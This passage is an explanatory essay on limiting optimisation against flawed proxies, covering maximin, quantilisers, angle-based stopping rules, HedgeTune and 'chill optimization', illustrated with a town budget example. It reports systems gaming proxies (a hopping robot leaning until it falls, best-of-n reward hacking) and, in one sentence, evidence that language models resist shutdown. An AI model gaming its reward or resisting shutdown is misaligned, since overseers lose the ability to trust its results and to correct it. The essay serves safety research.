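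The reply is good when the designer has given separate weights to separate hypotheses, but it doesn't apply to the agent with the levers. That agent avoided the only lever that would have given it evidence that the world was safe, and it was pessimistic because the designer had left the two kinds of world unweighted. Suppose the designer instead gave a weight q to "the world may be safe or risky" and the rest to "the world is safe". Once the agent knew which lever gave more reward, it would choose that lever if q was below 4%. This is the same threshold as the Bayesian's, so the designer can prevent extreme caution only by choosing a weight that could be wrong.

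Learners designed to achieve low regret can have the opposite fault. Kosoy's algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic between them, since it starts with whichever hypothesis guarantees the most reward. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, such a learner would try the lever with the higher reward until the evidence counted against it. That is sensible if the agent can recover from the loss, but disastrous otherwise.

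Cohen and Kosoy discussed this difference after Cohen noticed that infra-Bayesianism resembled his pessimistic agent, which defers to a mentor. Kosoy answered that the theories address different problems. Cohen's agent uses pessimism to avoid traps but needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism relaxes that requirement and mostly leaves traps aside. Cohen agreed that his proofs assume realizability, but maintained that the two rules for choosing actions are similar. Kosoy replied that it might be possible to combine the theories. Neither set of theorems alone protects against both traps and missing hypotheses.

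### Replacing the minimum

A less pessimistic rule gives a plan the score

t × (its best expected reward) + (1 − t) × (its worst expected reward)

for some t between 0 and 1. Under the hypothesis that a dam operator controls the river, the riverside clinic is worth anything from 0 to 2, so it scores 2t. It beats the hillside clinic, which is worth 1.55, if t is above 0.775. Kosoy has found that, for any fixed t, agents can learn some natural classes of hypotheses under this rule, as they can under maximin. Adding together the worst cases of two different reward functions, by contrast, gives a rule under which those classes are not learnable in general. It is an open question which other rules allow learning. If there turned out to be very few, that would be a new argument for maximin, which economists usually defend with axioms about preferences.

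*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* considers replacements for the minimum over a set of utility functions. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. This would help the planner whose set includes 0.1√y, because multiplying one member's scores by a constant doesn't change how the geometric mean ranks plans. If the set contains only the member w = 0.5 and 0.1√y, weighted equally, the plan with the highest geometric mean is about (1.76, 10.24, 0). Its true value is 1.509, compared with 1.155 for the maximin plan. The geometric mean still leaves out open land if no member's score depends on it.

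### From uncertain beliefs to uncertain values

The regret theorems assume that the agent knows its reward function. Appel and Kosoy's agent calculates its reward from its action and what it observes. The planner knows how many clinics and schools a budget pays for, but she doesn't know how to score the result.

Part of the mathematics carries over to utility functions. An expected utility combines a probability distribution with a utility function, and *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* swaps their roles, so that the agent takes the worst case over a convex set of utility functions instead of distributions. The paper also gives an update rule that keeps the agent to its original plan. As with beliefs, the rule must account for what would have happened in other branches of the future. A utility function that takes high values in those branches loses influence in this one, because the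 agent has less need to increase it here.

The guarantee about learning is harder to transfer. No theorem in these works covers an unknown reward function, so the rest of this argument is an extrapolation. An optimistic learner recovers from its mistakes because an overrated action produces disappointing results. But suppose the planner sells the open land because none of her value functions includes it. Afterwards she sees the clinics and schools she expected, and her functions score them as she expected, so nothing she observes counts against the functions.

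She could ask townspeople to rate each budget and treat their ratings as the reward. The theorems would then apply, but they would guarantee good ratings, which are only a proxy for the true value. Or she could treat the ratings as evidence about the true value. She would then need a hypothesis about how people's ratings relate to their values, and the ratings alone can't show whether that hypothesis is correct.

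The person who started the forum thread asks whether a worst-case agent would see any point in learning about human values, since it might expect the worst whatever it learned. For plain maximin, the minimax theorem implies that the worry is justified. If w can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest floor the planner can guarantee is 2.449. If she could learn the exact w before choosing, she would get best(w), whose lowest value over that range is also 2.449. A perfect survey therefore has no value to her under maximin, even though learning that w = 0.7 would let her reach 2.638.

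A weighted mixture can restore the incentive to ask. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that w is between 0.3 and 0.4 and that w is between 0.6 and 0.7. Without more information, her best plan is still (6, 6, 0), which scores 2.449. A survey that told her which range is right would raise her score to 2.498 in either case, so it would be worth up to 0.049 to her. A designer who wants a system to keep asking people what they value should therefore not put all the system's uncertainty about values into one unweighted set.

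The idea of a partial hypothesis may be more useful for values than the learning theorems are. The planner can state only what her records support instead of listing complete value functions. She can say that a budget giving t units to every area in the town's accounts is worth √t, and that no budget is worth less than zero. Her set contains every value function that fits this statement. Any unequal budget could be worth nothing, so maximin chooses (4, 4, 4), the best plan. The set includes the true value function, although nobody wrote it down. The planner doesn't need to know that people care about open land, as long as the accounts list it.

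For this protection, she gives up every improvement that departs from the old pattern. If townspeople really gave health and schooling weights of 0.45 each and land only 0.1, the best plan would be worth 2.232 to them, but she would still settle for 2. The protection also depends on her statement being true. If the accounts had no entry for open land, the same reasoning would lead her to (6, 6, 0), which has a promised value of 2.449 but a true value of 1.633.

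## Limiting how hard the set is optimised

The repairs so far depend on somebody listing the right thing, such as a value function, a feature or an entry in the accounts. A designer who doubts the list can also optimise less hard. The planner's true value falls only once she starts taking money from open land. If she stops before then, she does well even with a set that ignores land, but knowing when to stop is difficult.

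### Sampling from the best of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* (2016) takes a random good action instead of the best one. It needs a trusted distribution D of actions, such as the actions people take in the same situation, weighted by how often they take them. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from it. At q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it approaches the highest-scoring action that D allows. A system with an admissible set can use each action's floor as the proxy.

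Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it to sum to one divides each remaining probability by q. An action exactly at the cutoff may get less than this, and actions below it get nothing. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

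expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

If trusted behaviour causes a disaster once in a million times, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in ten thousand times. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are dangerous.

Suppose the planner collects 1,000 budgets from similar towns, one of which sold all its open land. If that town's budget has the highest floor, a system that maximises the floor will choose it. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 draws at random from the top ten budgets, so it chooses that one 10% of the time. This is still 100 times the rate among the towns, the most the bound allows.

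Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return an answer only if that answer appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n × D(a). Its expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the reference policy. This bound is reassuring for 10 draws but much less so for 10,000.

### A worst case over hidden harms

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) presents quantilisation as a maximin problem. The set contains every true value that equals the proxy minus a hidden harm whose average under D is at most k.

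To see why quantilising is the best choice, take any strategy S, and let t be the largest value of S(a)/D(a) over all actions. In the worst case, all the hidden harm is on the action where this ratio is largest, and S's expected harm is then t × k. A designer who accepts a particular t gets the highest proxy score by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as t allows, which is a quantiliser with q = 1/t. Its guaranteed true value is

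(average proxy score under Q) − k/q

This formula also helps the designer choose q. Suppose proxy scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.005 in the same units. The guarantee is then 1 − q/2 − 0.005/q, which is highest at q = 0.1, where it equals 0.9. Pure imitation (q = 1) guarantees only 0.495. As q approaches zero, the guarantee falls without limit.

The guarantee does not cover hidden benefits. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1. The average hidden effect under D is zero, but all the top-ranked actions may come from the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be as large as c, the guarantee drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 0.01. If there is no limit on hidden benefits or harms, only imitation has any guarantee.

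Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. Suppose a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions in a row. If each decision causes a separate harm, the total is at most ten times what trusted behaviour would cause. But a harm that requires one particular sequence of ten actions could become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ranking and sampling whole sequences rather than single actions would reduce this factor to 10. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

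Quantilisation also depends on the base distribution D being safe. In the discussion of *When to use quantilization*, a commenter describes choosing teachers at random from those whose pupils' test scores pass a threshold. This works if the amount of inflated performance in the pool is fixed, but teachers who know about the threshold may inflate their results further, and the pool is then no longer the one the designer trusted. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers in its analysis, with a base distribution that is uniform over the available outcomes. Sampling from the top of a uniform distribution is not really mild, because nobody has a reason to trust that distribution.

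A related worry is that a system satisfied with a "good enough" result might build a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get one. MIRI answers that a quantiliser is unlikely to do this if handing control to a maximiser is very unlikely under D. This answer is sound as long as people rarely hand over control in this way, but it gets weaker as they delegate more of their ordinary work to powerful optimisers.

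Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations for each. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward. The system that optimised the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than optimisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilisers learned from limited samples and only approximated the ideal distribution, so the experiments tested the practical method more than the theorem.

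### The geometry of Goodhart's law

A designer without a trusted distribution may still have some idea of how wrong the proxy is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such an estimate to decide when to stop optimising the proxy.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's score is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The possible combinations of frequencies form a convex solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Once we remove any part of the rewards that no policy can affect, the angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

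Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, it moves straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface. The new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, in which case the true reward starts to fall.

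The stopping rule follows from the same picture. Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy, and suppose the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the step. The step then lowers the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Since cos φ measures how fast the proxy rises, training should stop when

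(gain in proxy score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

The planner can apply this rule if she describes each plan by (√x, √y, √z), which turns value functions into directions. Her maximin plan maximises the composite with w = 0.5, so her proxy has weights (1/2, 1/2, 0). The true value has weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the angle between the two weight vectors is 35.3°. Her budget limit becomes part of a sphere, but the same argument still applies.

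She first divides her 3 unspent units between health and schooling, which moves her exactly along the proxy's direction. At the budget limit, the path turns towards less land, and the proxy rises at half its earlier rate. That is less than sin 35.3°, or 0.577, so she stops at (4.5, 4.5, 3), with a true value of 1.992. Any assumed angle from 30° to 90° gives the same plan. If she assumed 10°, she would continue to about (5.82, 5.82, 0.36), where the true value is 1.809.

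The planner's description of a plan has to include land, even if she doesn't suspect that land is valuable. If the description covered only health and schooling, the path would seem to go straight from (3, 3) to (6, 6), and the rule would never require her to stop.

This method also protects against a set, the set of all reward functions within θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues also show how to find the policy with the best worst case over the whole set. The planner's result depends on the reference point. If each function scores a plan by its improvement on the start, maximin over the set chooses (4.5, 4.5, 3), the same plan as the stopping rule. If she uses raw scores, maximin chooses (6, 6, 0), because the set also contains functions that treat land as harmful, and these give the lowest scores to plans with land.

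Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule loses this much reward because it stops as soon as any function in the set would fall, even though most of the others would still rise.

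Overestimating the angle θ may stop training too soon, but underestimating it can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

### Finding the turning point with true scores

Later work on language models replaces the angle with a sample of true scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling and a softer version that picks among the n answers with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). As λ increases, the choice goes from nearly random to nearly always the top-scoring answer. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses answers with both proxy and true scores to find the n or λ at which the average true reward stops rising. The true scores can come from a slower, more reliable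 judge, and the developer needs them only once.

One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy deliberately made wrong about the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A second test used trained reward models as proxies. Some of them disagreed with the true reward throughout, and in those cases the best choice was to ignore the proxy and use the reference policy.

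HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it is false for some of these rewards. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of best-of-n then rises from 0.110 for one draw to 0.130 for two, falls to 0.088 for seven, and rises again to 0.182 for twenty. For best-of-n, the theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. A developer should therefore plot the whole curve instead of relying on the first turning point the algorithm finds.

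In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a suitable strength of optimisation can exist even when the designer conveys very little about the true reward. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the particular environment. If some of these policies are actually better than others, then for any limit on the information conveyed, however small, some proxy within that limit will improve on the starting point when optimised to the right strength. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The theorem doesn't tell a designer how to find the right strength, and it doesn't apply to every proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

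### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes a method that needs no numbers, which he calls "chill optimization". The people in charge build the best proxy available, start optimising it, and stop if the true value begins to fall. They then look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know whether the true value is going up or down, but they don't need to measure it. The method may never reach the best outcome, and it may bring no improvement if the true value falls from the first step.

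People may also notice the fall too late. Suppose the planner has reached (4.5, 4.5, 3) and then moves half a unit a year from land to health and schooling:

| Year | Land left | True value | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.992 | – |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.980 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.962 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.936 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.897 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.834 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.633 | 0.201 |

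If townspeople notice only falls of at least 0.05 in a year, the first one they notice is in year 5, when half a unit of land is left. If they take another year to react, all the land is gone. They would notice sooner if they compared each year with year 0, because the total fall passes 0.05 in year 3.

Neth himself raises the problem of delayed effects, and adds that people may not know why things are getting worse. A flood could lower the true value even though the planner's policy is helping, or a good harvest could hide the damage her policy does. She could compare her town with similar towns that kept their old budgets, but a company whose AI system operates worldwide may have nothing to compare it with.

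People must also be able to stop the system. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He argues that making a system accept shutdown is still easier than building the right proxy for every situation. But shutting a system down doesn't undo what it has already done.

### What each method has to know

| Method | What the designer must know | When it fails |
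|---|---|---|
| Quantilising | A distribution of actions with little hidden harm | The distribution is unsafe, hides large benefits, or is safe only for single decisions |
| Stopping by angle | An upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | The limit is too low, or the description of a policy omits something important |
| Calibrating with true scores | True scores for a sample of outcomes | The scores share the proxy's errors, or the sample misses rare outcomes |
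| Stopping on decline | Whether things are getting worse, and how to stop the system | The signal comes late, has another cause, or follows an irreversible step |

Quantilising makes the most sense where people have done similar work many times and recorded what went wrong. The angle is hard to interpret outside small simulations, but its guarantee is the only one of these that requires neither trusted behaviour nor feedback during use. Developers of language models can often have reliable judges score a sample, so calibration is probably the most practical method for them. A designer can also combine the methods, for example by quantilising over familiar budgets and stopping if residents report a decline.

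### The cost of holding back

MIRI acknowledges that mild optimisation reduces benefits as well as risks. The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q limits the probability of good actions as well as bad ones, and a quantiliser never takes an action outside D, however good it is. The safety theorem for Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly limits both good and bad actions. Marklund and colleagues also accept that limiting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce, and they consider reducing the risk without this loss an important open problem.

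Some of the lost benefit was only apparent. In the tests by Khalaf and colleagues, weaker selection raised the true reward, because the strongest selection chose answers whose proxy scores were too high. But selection can also be too weak. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test in which a robot's controller chose among 75 candidate actions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings of a soft selection rule raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the softest setting lost most of that gain.

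Another reply is that some tasks need only a modest improvement on what people already do. *When to use quantilization* gives two further conditions that such a task must meet. The proxy and the demonstrations must together include everything important, and the system must not make rare, unseen benefits less common. The paper leaves open whether any very important task meets these conditions. Taylor also suggested limiting a system's impact only in a chosen domain. Like leaving land at its starting level, this requires the planner to know what to protect.

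Competition is the harder problem, because a developer that optimises harder will usually get higher proxy scores, and customers who see only those scores may prefer its product. Independent tests of true quality would help when the extra score doesn't reflect better quality, but not when the gains are real and go to the customer while the risk falls on everyone else. In that situation, a developer that holds back loses business whichever stopping rule it uses, unless its competitors have to hold back too.
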